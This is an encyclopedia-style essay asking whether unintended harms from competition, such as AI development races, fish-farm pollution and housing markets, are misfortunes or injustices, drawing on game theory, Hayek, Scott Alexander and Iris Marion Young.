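# Unintended Harms from Competition and Misaligned Incentives, and Whether They Are Injustices

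## How competition can cause harm that nobody intends

Competition between firms, states or individuals sometimes produces serious harm that none of the competitors wants. Here, an unintended harm is one that nobody aims at or chooses as a means, whether or not anybody foresaw it. Companies that burn fossil fuels warm a climate in which their own owners live, and a manufacturer that hurries a product to market may skip tests that it would prefer the whole industry to run. Economists have long studied how this happens, while moral and political philosophers ask whether the people who suffer such harm are merely unlucky or have suffered an injustice. Many recent authors raise that question about artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies compete to build the most capable systems, but the problem predates AI.

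Suppose two developers, A and B, are building the same kind of product, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The market is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Each fast developer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each developer 100 and cost outsiders, who face the danger but don't compete, 1,000 in total.

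If both developers are careful, there is no disaster and each keeps 50. If only A is fast, the chance of disaster is 10%, so each developer's expected loss is 10 (a tenth of 100), which leaves A with 80 − 10 = 70 and B with 20 − 10 = 10. If both are fast, the chance rises to 20%, and each is left with 50 − 20 = 30.

| Choices | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0 |
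| A fast, B careful | 70 | 10 | −100 |
| A careful, B fast | 10 | 70 | −100 |
| Both fast | 30 | 30 | −200 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 30 by being fast and 10 by being careful. A therefore gets 20 more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are fast and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful.

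Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. Here the payoffs are 70 > 50 > 30 > 10. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, and it does not depend on distrust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) weighs a company's two options by the probability p that its rival will cooperate. Applied to this race, that method gives care a value of 50p + 10(1 − p) and haste a value of 70p + 30(1 − p). Haste is therefore worth 20 more for every value of p, so A's reason to hurry is just as strong when A is certain that B will be careful.

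Competition makes rushing profitable. A developer with no competitors would earn 100 by being careful and 90 by being fast, so it would be careful. Developers that do have competitors may well want an agreement to stop racing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines this proposal with a formal model of two racing firms.

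A truce between the developers would also spare the outsiders, but neither developer takes the outsiders' losses into account. Economists call a loss an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Each decision to be fast adds 120 to the expected losses from disaster (10 for each developer and 100 for outsiders), but the developer who makes the decision bears only 10. If each developer had to compensate outsiders for the risk it added, being fast would cost it another 100, and being careful would be the better choice. Askell and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who did not buy the car and so cannot punish its maker by switching to another brand.

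How closely real industries resemble the example is an empirical question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, were more guarded, conceding that being first may bring no advantage because late entrants can learn from the leader and save on research. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a good deal from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and market pressure had made carelessness expensive. Laws and customers can therefore prevent a race in the strict sense, where each competitor gains by taking less care whatever the others do.

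*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Neither pattern can appear in the two-developer example, because each developer moves once and neither starts behind. Repeated play probably gives real competitors more scope to restrain each other than the table suggests, and more temptation to choose the unsafe option once they are losing.

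### Who pays for the disaster

Two changes to the example leave the developers' behaviour as it was and alter who suffers from it.

In one variant, the developers bear none of the loss from a disaster. They get 50 each if both are careful, 80 and 20 if only one is fast, and 50 each if both are fast. Each now gains 30 by being fast, whatever the other does. But two fast developers are no worse off than two careful ones, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers have no selfish reason to agree on restraint. The outsiders bear the whole expected loss of 200. Competition also explains less of the harm here, because a lone developer would earn 100 whether it was careful or fast, and even the smallest saving from haste would be enough to make it careless.

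In the other variant there are no outsiders, so all the harm falls on the racers. The developers' payoffs are the same as in the original race (50, 70, 10 and 30), so they face the same predicament. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, similarly distinguishes an ordinary externality, which harms only third parties, from a catastrophe that harms every competitor equally. In the example, a shared disaster would stop the race if each developer's loss from it were more than 300, because a tenth of that loss would exceed the 30 that haste gains in market share. In Tan's model, where the rival is already accelerating, even a very large shared catastrophe does not stop the race.

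The three cases may call for different moral verdicts. When only racers suffer, every victim also contributed to the danger and hoped to profit by doing so. A can't easily complain about B's haste, because A rushed too. The loss resembles a traffic jam, in which each driver helps delay the others. A racer might still have some complaint, for instance if it offered a truce and was refused.

Nobody can make that reply to outsiders who bear all the losses, because they could not win any share of the prize or do anything to lower the risk. The developers as a pair do not profit at the outsiders' expense, since they collect 100 between them whether both are careful or both are fast. The outsiders' loss of 200 therefore benefits nobody, which makes it hard to call exploitation but also hard to justify.

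The original race mixes the two situations. Its developers can truthfully tell outsiders that they face the same danger themselves and would rather not. It is unclear how well this answers the outsiders' objection. A father who speeds with his own children in the car shows that he does not think the risk is very great, but this does not give him a right to endanger pedestrians. Real outsiders may also benefit, as customers or as patients whom the new product cures, and a verdict would then have to consider whether the gains and dangers fall on the same people.

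### Intention, foresight, recklessness and negligence

Competitors who cause a disaster can usually say, often truthfully, that nobody intended it. They may still be responsible, because intention is only one of the states of mind for which people have to answer. Criminal lawyers have distinguished these states with particular care, and the definitions in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, are also useful outside the courtroom.

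A person intends a harm when their conscious object is to cause it. In a 2021 case about the meaning of "violent felony" (full text on FindLaw), Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court gave the example of a driver who steers straight at a hated neighbour. A person causes harm with foresight, or "knowingly" in the Code's language, when they are aware that the harm is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on, even though the driver would have preferred a clear road. A person is reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as people do when they text while driving. A person is negligent when they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it, like a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. For both recklessness and negligence,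 the Code requires a gross departure from the conduct expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person in that situation.

The developers in the example do not aim at a disaster, and at a chance of 10% or 20% they cannot be practically certain of one. But they know the odds, so whether they are reckless depends on whether the risk is unjustifiable. A developer will argue that competition justified the risk because a rival was going ahead regardless, but it still knew of the danger. This justification is weak here because the risks add up. Even when B is already fast, A's haste raises the chance of disaster by another 10 percentage points, for a private gain of 20 against an expected loss to outsiders of 100. The argument would be stronger in a race where the danger came only from whoever finished first and where a careful developer who dropped back would merely hand the lead to a careless one.

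The line between recklessness and foresight is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden v. United States* (2021), called the difference one of degree. Repetition can turn recklessness into foresight. A single race between two fast developers carries a 20% chance of disaster, but across twenty independent races the chance of at least one disaster is about 99%. Someone who oversees the whole industry could then be practically certain of a harm that each developer only risked. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly argues that the small risks from decisions to release AI systems accumulate across many actors, even though no one decision raises the danger by much.

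Some competitors will not know the odds of causing harm, and ignorance sometimes excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses John, who presses a wall button he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, breaking her arm. If John had no way of knowing, it seems wrong to blame him. If he ignored a sign above the button, most philosophers think his ignorance does not excuse him. The case is relevant to races because competitors often gain speed by skipping the tests that would have revealed the danger. Askell and colleagues allow that a company may fall short on safety without deciding to, because it did not foresee what its small investments in safety would lead to. Other companies may see the danger. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),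 a survey of 272 specialists, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. This forecast does not prove that any particular firm will act this way, but doing so would be at least reckless.

Many moral philosophers give intention special weight. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that would be impermissible to cause as a means can be permissible to cause as a side effect. The usual illustration compares a bomber who kills civilians to spread terror with one who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, not intending a harm is never enough to justify it, so competitors can't rely on that alone. The good end must be weighty enough to compensate for the harm, and plausible versions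 of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm they foresee, even when doing so disadvantages them.

People who cause a harm without intending it may still have foreseen it, or been reckless or negligent. None of these applies if no reasonable person could have noticed the danger.

### Bad, wrong and unjust

An event is bad when it leaves someone worse off, whatever caused it. Lightning that burns down a barn is bad. An act is wrong when the person who did it ought not to have done it, even if nothing bad results. A driver who runs a stop sign at an empty crossing while texting still acts wrongly.

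Injustice is usually narrower than wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice describes just treatment as something due to each person, which they can rightfully claim from another person or an institution. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill tied injustice to a hurt done to "some assignable person" whose right the act violates. On this view, a thief who takes a purse acts unjustly because the owner has a right to it. A rich man who gives nothing away acts wrongly but not unjustly, because no particular poor person has a right to his money.

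There may also be injustice in which nobody acts wrongly. People readily call a patent system or a tax code unjust without first asking who misbehaved, though the idea sounds paradoxical when applied to crimes such as theft. In a race between competitors, this kind of injustice can be hard to identify. The danger may be spread over so many outsiders that none can point to much of a loss before the disaster happens, and there may be so many competitors that none seems to have contributed much to it. Writers on AI policy sometimes call such a danger a structural risk, because it arises from the way a technology and the incentives around it shape each other, without a clear accident or misuse.

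Whether a harm is called bad luck or an injustice has practical consequences. Victims of bad luck can ask for help, which decent people may give, but victims of injustice can demand a remedy they are owed. Resentment is also a fitting response to an injustice, though not to a misfortune such as a storm.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a serious harm that competition produces, and that nobody intends, is only bad or can also be a wrong, an injustice or even a form of oppression. They also disagree about what the participants owe if none of them is to blame. There are four main views. Some regard these harms as misfortunes or coordination failures, to be addressed with better incentives rather than blame. Others hold that a social structure, meaning the rules, resources and linked positions that shape what people can do, can be unjust even when everyone within it behaves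 acceptably. Their critics reply that an injustice requires a culprit, some person or organisation whose wrongful act, omission or attitude helped to produce the harm. On the fourth view, the wrong is that competitors have the power to expose other people to danger and those people have no control over whether they use it, which is objectionable even if no disaster happens.

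## The view that these harms are misfortunes or coordination failures

People who hold the first view accept that competition can cause terrible harm, but they doubt that "injustice" is the right word for it, or a useful one. Some rely on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) about what can be just or unjust at all. Others, including many economists and writers on AI, care more about what caused the harm and how to prevent it.

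### Hayek on outcomes that nobody decides

Hayek was writing about incomes rather than disasters. He began from the claim that justice concerns how people treat one another. A person acts justly by following rules that apply to everyone, such as those against theft and fraud. But nobody decides what each person earns in a market. A nurse's wage depends on the choices of millions of people, and no one knows all the circumstances behind them. Hayek concluded that unless somebody broke the rules, no one has treated the nurse unjustly, and the wage is neither just nor unjust. He thought the phrase "social justice" was nonsense, like "a moral stone".

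Hayek admitted that many market outcomes would be very unjust if somebody had allocated them deliberately. He noted that people feel they are unjust anyway, but that people feel the same way when a family suffers repeated calamities that are nobody's fault. He argued that incomes could match a standard of justice only if an authority told everyone what to do, as in an army. He thought it better to accept some undeserved failures, because markets use knowledge scattered among millions of people and improve nearly everyone's chances.

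In the race between developers A and B, the 20% chance of disaster resulted from two separate decisions, and neither developer chose it. A follower of Hayek could say that the harm to outsiders is a calamity, and that it is an injustice only if A or B broke a rule of just conduct.

Hayek's argument is less convincing for races than for wages. It relies on nobody intending or foreseeing market results, whereas A and B know the odds. His reason for tolerating undeserved losses also doesn't apply. Econlib's *Social Justice as a Tribal Remainder* summarizes him as holding that general rules are good when they increase the opportunities of any unknown person picked at random, but the race leaves both developers and all the outsiders with worse prospects than careful development would. Perhaps the best Hayekian response is to add a rule of just conduct that forbids people to expose others to such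 dangers. A and B would then be acting unjustly by the ordinary standard for individuals, and nobody would need to call the outcome itself unjust.

### Systems that nobody likes and nobody can leave

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) focuses more on why bad systems last than on what justice means. He uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to stand for whatever keeps a system going when everyone hates it. He imagines a country where all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen, including the leaders, would like to stop, but anyone who stops alone will die.

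A gentler example concerns a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody filters their waste, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter gains $299 a month whatever the other owners do, because this saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra pollution. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. In Alexander's story, every owner except Mike signs a pact to run filters. Mike then earns $999 a month while the others earn $699, and before long some of them switch off their filters too.

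If the neighbours shame Mike into selling the farm, the new owner will also gain $299 a month by switching off the filter, so the lake will be no safer. If owners who keep their filters on go bankrupt first, competition will gradually leave the farms to the people who least mind polluting the lake. People who hold this view therefore worry that blame distracts from the incentive and makes firms hide dangers they might otherwise discuss. But blame can also be an incentive. If the neighbours' contempt bothered Mike more than losing $299 a month, he would keep the filter on.

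The usual remedies all make pollution unprofitable. The simplest is a rule that every farm must run a filter, enforced with inspections and fines. A tax on waste would also work if it came to more than $299 a month. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou would set it at $999, the harm each farm does to the others. An owner whose filter would cost $1,200 could then pay the tax and pollute, and on this view would be doing nothing wrong.

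A liability law requires polluters to compensate their victims. But few people will sue over a dollar a month unless they can sue together, and a company that causes a catastrophe may owe far more than it owns. Where competitors answer to different governments, no single authority can impose a rule or a tax, so the governments need a treaty with monitoring and penalties, and one of them may refuse to cooperate. All these remedies are based on the idea that the harm is a cost that has fallen on the wrong people. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni criticises this description for leaving out the power to impose that cost.

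### How dangerous a race can become

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors, and what they know about one another, affect the danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

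A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The team also loses ε/n in expectation, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When e and μ both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance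 of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would get at most s − Δ from winning that way, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

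Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

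Five teams are usually more dangerous than two here, and information about rivals increases the danger, because a leader that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions. But extra teams can make a disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

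Whether such a disaster would be a mere misfortune depends partly on the source of the enmity, e. A team with no enmity gains nothing by winning, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. Enmity could be hatred of a rival, for which people can reasonably blame a team, or just the money lost by coming second. The model treats the two alike, and it omits everyone outside the teams.

Each team in this model chooses only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course.

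Knowledge has the opposite effect in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities, a firm that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, a team with information about its rival learns only how close that rival is. When firms can respond to each other, they also learn whether the rival is still holding back. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so the later result probably applies better to them.

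Newer work mostly supports the earlier finding about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

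Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons AI companies rush. Each company wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow only partway, and the benefit would be much smaller.

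The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Making companies pay for the danger they create would therefore remove only part of the problem. These percentages are rough because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at that speed, which attributed to the contest whatever the other causes could not explain.

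Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but includes no speed limit or penalties. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much from hurrying as before.

### Outcomes that people could foresee and change

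The British political philosopher Raymond Plant replied to Hayek that people can be responsible for an outcome that none of them intended. Even though nobody can predict which worker a market will impoverish, people who enter it with little property and few skills will predictably tend to end up with the least. If citizens can foresee this pattern and could change it, leaving it alone is a choice. Plant also argued that injustice can lie in how people respond to a harm, whatever caused it, for example in whether they help those made homeless by a flood.

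Hayek partly concedes the point about choice when he writes that "we consent to retain, and agree to enforce" the rules of the market. He defended keeping them on the grounds that correcting people's incomes would require a government to direct their lives. This is a serious objection to a scheme for paying everyone what they deserve, but not to a speed limit or a compulsory safety test, which applies to all competitors alike and can leave them free in other respects. Hayek also exempted market rewards from judgments of justice partly because he thought no generally applicable principle could alter them, but such a principle is available for many competitive races.

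It is harder to say who could put it into effect. If one government restrains its companies and the others do not, the danger may move abroad. The governments are then in the same position as the fish farmers, because they could stop the harm together but each may be unable to stop it alone. Plant's argument works best against a single state that could pass an effective law and doesn't. Where no state can do so alone, it is less clear whose choice the outcome is, and Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice is partly an attempt to answer that.

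The political theorist Judith Shklar doubted that anyone could draw a fixed line between misfortune and injustice. Her example in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) is an earthquake that looks like bad luck until the survivors learn that builders ignored the construction code or that officials had made no preparations. Where people draw the line depends partly on whether they are willing to act on the victims' behalf, and those who would have to pay for a remedy have a motive to say that nothing could have been done. Citizens and officials who stand by when they could prevent harm to others commit what Shklar called passive injustice. She wanted victims to be heard before anyone dismissed the event as bad luck, although she knew that victims sometimes blame the wrong people.

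On Shklar's account, anyone who calls a race a coordination failure is taking a political position, and one that suits the competitors. Defenders of the first view could accept this and reply that the label should be judged by its results. If talking about incentives gets filters onto the fish farms sooner than making accusations does, people should talk about incentives. But it's not obvious that talking about incentives works faster. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 amid public outrage over thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Anger at particular companies and officials can create political support for the kind of rule this view recommends.

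### How much coordination failure explains

Critics of *Meditations on Moloch* have also questioned its factual claims. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's examples and finds that most of the expected collapses have not happened. Coffee growers do not keep poisoning their customers, people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often cooperate, and many of America's allies have spent less on their armies than it would like. Mowshowitz thinks the pessimists assume that all competition is nearly perfect, so that any firm that acts on its scruples soon fails. Most firms have some room to be decent, although Mowshowitz doubts that this would save anyone from AGI or another extremely powerful optimiser.

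Defenders of the first view can welcome much of this, since the laws, reputations and repeated dealings that prevent collapse are the kind of remedy they recommend. But this also means that a company that could have afforded to be careful can't excuse its carelessness by saying the market forced it.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness can triumph if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. If that means an owner values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it would not be enough on the lake. The owner would count the harm to the other 999 farms as about $50, against a gain of $299. In the two-developer race, a developer that rushes gains 20 and makes others lose 140 (40 for its rival and 100 for outsiders), so it would have to value other people's losses at no less than a seventh of its own to hold back.

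But if a disaster did ten times as much harm to outsiders, the haste would cause others losses of 1,040, and a developer that valued their losses at 2% of its own would choose to be careful. The worse the possible disaster, the less concern for others it takes to stop the race. A developer that races anyway must either think the danger is small or care very little about the people it endangers. It may be hard to blame a developer for giving in to strong pressure, but such indifference is a reason to blame it.

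Some competitors may have misjudged their own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the race is in nobody's self-interest, because it is more dangerous than its supporters believe and the winner may gain less than they expect. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) also rejects the standard picture and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. If these critics are right, the competitors are making a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, rather than being trapped by their incentives. Better information might correct that mistake without a treaty.

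The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to treating coordination failure as a cause. In his dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, a character blames most human suffering, such as famine and incurable disease, on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who represents missing technology. His friend protests that technology is hard to invent and that nothing is holding it back. The first character replies that the same is true of coordination. Institutions such as the limited liability company took as much ingenuity to create as the steam engine, and people also had to protect them from misuse. On this account, discord is the normal condition, and it is misleading to call it a "failure" whenever people have not yet found a way out.

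If Ngo is right, some races are closer to misfortune than even Alexander supposed, because nobody is at fault for lacking an institution that nobody yet knows how to build. But an industry that lobbies against having to test its products before selling them doesn't have this excuse, because drug companies already have to run similar tests.

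## The view that a social structure can be unjust without a wrongdoer

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young uses an example from the housing market to argue that people can suffer an injustice even when everyone they deal with has treated them acceptably.

Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down city apartment building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses and would like to live closer to work. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help, but most homes near the mall are family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from the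 mall. The bus would take too long, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then she learns that the landlord, like most, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She cannot pay it, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

Nobody in the story cheats or bullies Sandy. Her old landlord may have sold the building because he could no longer afford to maintain it, as Himmelreich and Lim suggest in *AI and Structural Injustice*. The developer is making a lawful investment, and the new landlord wants some protection against tenants who don't pay.

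Young nevertheless calls Sandy's situation an injustice, because Sandy did nothing to deserve it and because its causes are social, unlike those of a lightning strike. Where nobody builds non-profit housing on a large scale, the normal workings of lending, planning, building and land-use rules predictably leave a prosperous city with too few decent homes that poorer people can afford. Luck egalitarians, who think people suffer injustice whenever they are badly off through no fault of their own, would also want to compensate someone struck by lightning, but Young thought it important to distinguish the two cases.

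A harm can be predictable and have social causes without being unjust. Friday evening traffic jams fit that description, and few people would call them an injustice. Young admits that some readers will dispute her judgment that Sandy's situation is unjust, but she assumes it for the rest of the lecture. A fuller defence has to explain which harms count as injustices and how they must be distributed among people.

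### What makes a structure unjust

Young counts rules, resources and positions such as tenant or zoning official as parts of a social structure, along with the physical results of old decisions, such as where a city put its highways and rail lines. But a structure exists only through what people do, and they often keep it going by acting sensibly. Sandy prefers the suburbs partly because most people think they are safer and more comfortable. As people act on that belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, which makes the belief truer. Sandy has therefore contributed in a small way to the process that harms her by making the places she and everyone else consider desirable too expensive for her.

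Young borrowed the term "counter-finality" from Jean-Paul Sartre to describe a collective result that nobody intends and that may defeat everyone's intentions. The race between developers A and B, in which each ends up with 30 instead of 50, is a simple example.

Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), defines structural injustice as a condition in which social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities. The same processes must also enable other people to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own capacities.

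This definition refers to social processes, which excludes harm from lightning or from a single thief who steals a tenant's deposit. "Large groups" means that the complaint belongs to everyone in Sandy's position, whatever their personal qualities. Because a threat is enough, a tenant who finds an apartment the day before eviction has still suffered the injustice. This matters for competitive races, in which outsiders may live with a danger for years before any disaster, or may escape it by luck. The mention of capacities limits the definition to serious harms, such as an insecure home, which affects health, work and children's schooling in a way that a slow drive home does not.

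The clause about other people's opportunities makes structural injustice a relation between groups. The market that threatens Sandy with homelessness also lets richer people buy renovated apartments in the city centre. They need not want her to leave, or even benefit from her troubles, as long as the same processes serve them well. A Friday traffic jam doesn't fit this clause because it delays nearly everyone alike.

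Young also says that participants often cannot trace a particular harm to a particular act. Someone who buys a renovated apartment contributes to a process that displaces poorer tenants, but nobody can say that this purchase made Sandy's landlord sell. In the 2011 book, as Jugov (2025) explains in *What is Structural Injustice?*, individual contributions are neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, and the participants do not intend it and cannot foresee it. This describes a housing market much better than a race between companies A and B, which each know how much their own haste adds to the danger. When there are only a few competitors and they understand the danger, most of Young's reasons for not blaming them no longer apply, although the people they endanger may be as badly placed as Sandy.

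Hayek would reply that justice applies only to how people treat one another. Young thinks it applies first to how a society's institutions work together, and to individual conduct only as a part of that. She thinks harms like Sandy's look like misfortunes because people tend to search, as a court does, for someone whose act caused the harm, and conclude that it was bad luck when they can't find anyone. Her model of responsibility does not depend on blame.

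### What a structural explanation adds

Himmelreich and Lim describe a case from American medicine in which a search for biased or careless people would miss most of the problem. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra outpatient care. In 2019 researchers found that it was less likely to select Black patients than white patients who were equally ill. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programmes from 17.7% to more than 46%. The algorithm was designed to predict medical costs, and it did this well, with about the same accuracy for Black patients as for white ones. Its designers had assumed that costs were a good measure of illness, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

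Some of this gap may come from doctors who respond less readily to Black patients, often because of stereotypes they have absorbed without noticing. Other causes would remain even if every doctor were fair. Many Black patients live further from medical care. Black Americans also trust the medical system less, which may lead some to use it less. Too few Black Americans know about the Tuskegee study for it to explain this distrust directly, though people often cite it as the cause. In that study, government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

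If the hospitals had replaced the designers with less prejudiced people who used the same cost data, the result would have been the same, just as a new owner of Mike's fish farm would have had the same reason to switch off the filter. A structural explanation identifies what would have to change instead, which here is the use of costs to measure illness and the underlying reasons for the unequal spending. It can also show how harms that look minor on their own add up. Missing one outpatient programme may not do much damage, but a patient who also lives far from a clinic and gets less attention there can end up much sicker.

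The designers still made a choice. They could have checked whether costs matched illness, as the researchers later did, and anyone who makes the same assumption today is probably negligent. The structure explains why their mistake hurt Black patients in particular, but it doesn't excuse the mistake.

A structural explanation also does not establish that an outcome is unjust. Himmelreich and Lim take for granted that Sandy suffers an injustice and say that a theory of justice has to explain why. They suggest that people can demand a justification for the power that social arrangements give others over them, and that a society that persistently disadvantages people because of their race cannot provide one. This demand separates their view from Scott Alexander's in *Meditations on Moloch*, which also attributes terrible outcomes to systems. Someone can explain how the fish farmers became trapped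 without claiming that anyone owes them a way out.

### Oppression without an oppressor

Before she wrote about Sandy, Young had used a stronger word, oppression, for harms of this kind. Her *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014) reprints a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*. She follows American social movements of the 1960s and 1970s, which extended the word beyond its usual association with tyrants to cover what some groups suffer through "the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society", including market mechanisms, bureaucratic routines and stereotypes. For Young, an oppressed group need not have a corresponding oppressing group, because most of the people who sustain the process are only doing their jobs. But some other group always enjoys privileges by comparison.

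Young distinguishes oppression from domination. Oppression limits people's ability to develop and use their capacities and to express their needs, thoughts and feelings. Domination keeps people from helping to decide what they do and the conditions in which they do it. A well-paid engineer whose employer makes every important decision may be dominated without being oppressed. Philosophers who hold the fourth view use "domination" differently, to mean being subject to someone else's power to interfere, without control over that power.

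Young listed five forms, or "faces", of oppression and thought that any one was enough to make a group oppressed. She did not think oppression had a single definition, because women, Black Americans, old people and disabled people do not all suffer it in the same way.

| Form of oppression | What happens to the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Another group steadily benefits from its labour without giving a comparable return | Wives whose unpaid work frees their husbands for careers |
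| Marginalisation | The labour system cannot or will not use its members | Older workers who lose their jobs and can't find new ones |
| Powerlessness | Its members take orders, rarely give them, and get little respect | Labourers who work under professional supervision |
| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone | A minority that appears in films only as a stereotype |
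| Violence | Its members may face attack simply for belonging to it | Gay men harassed on the street |

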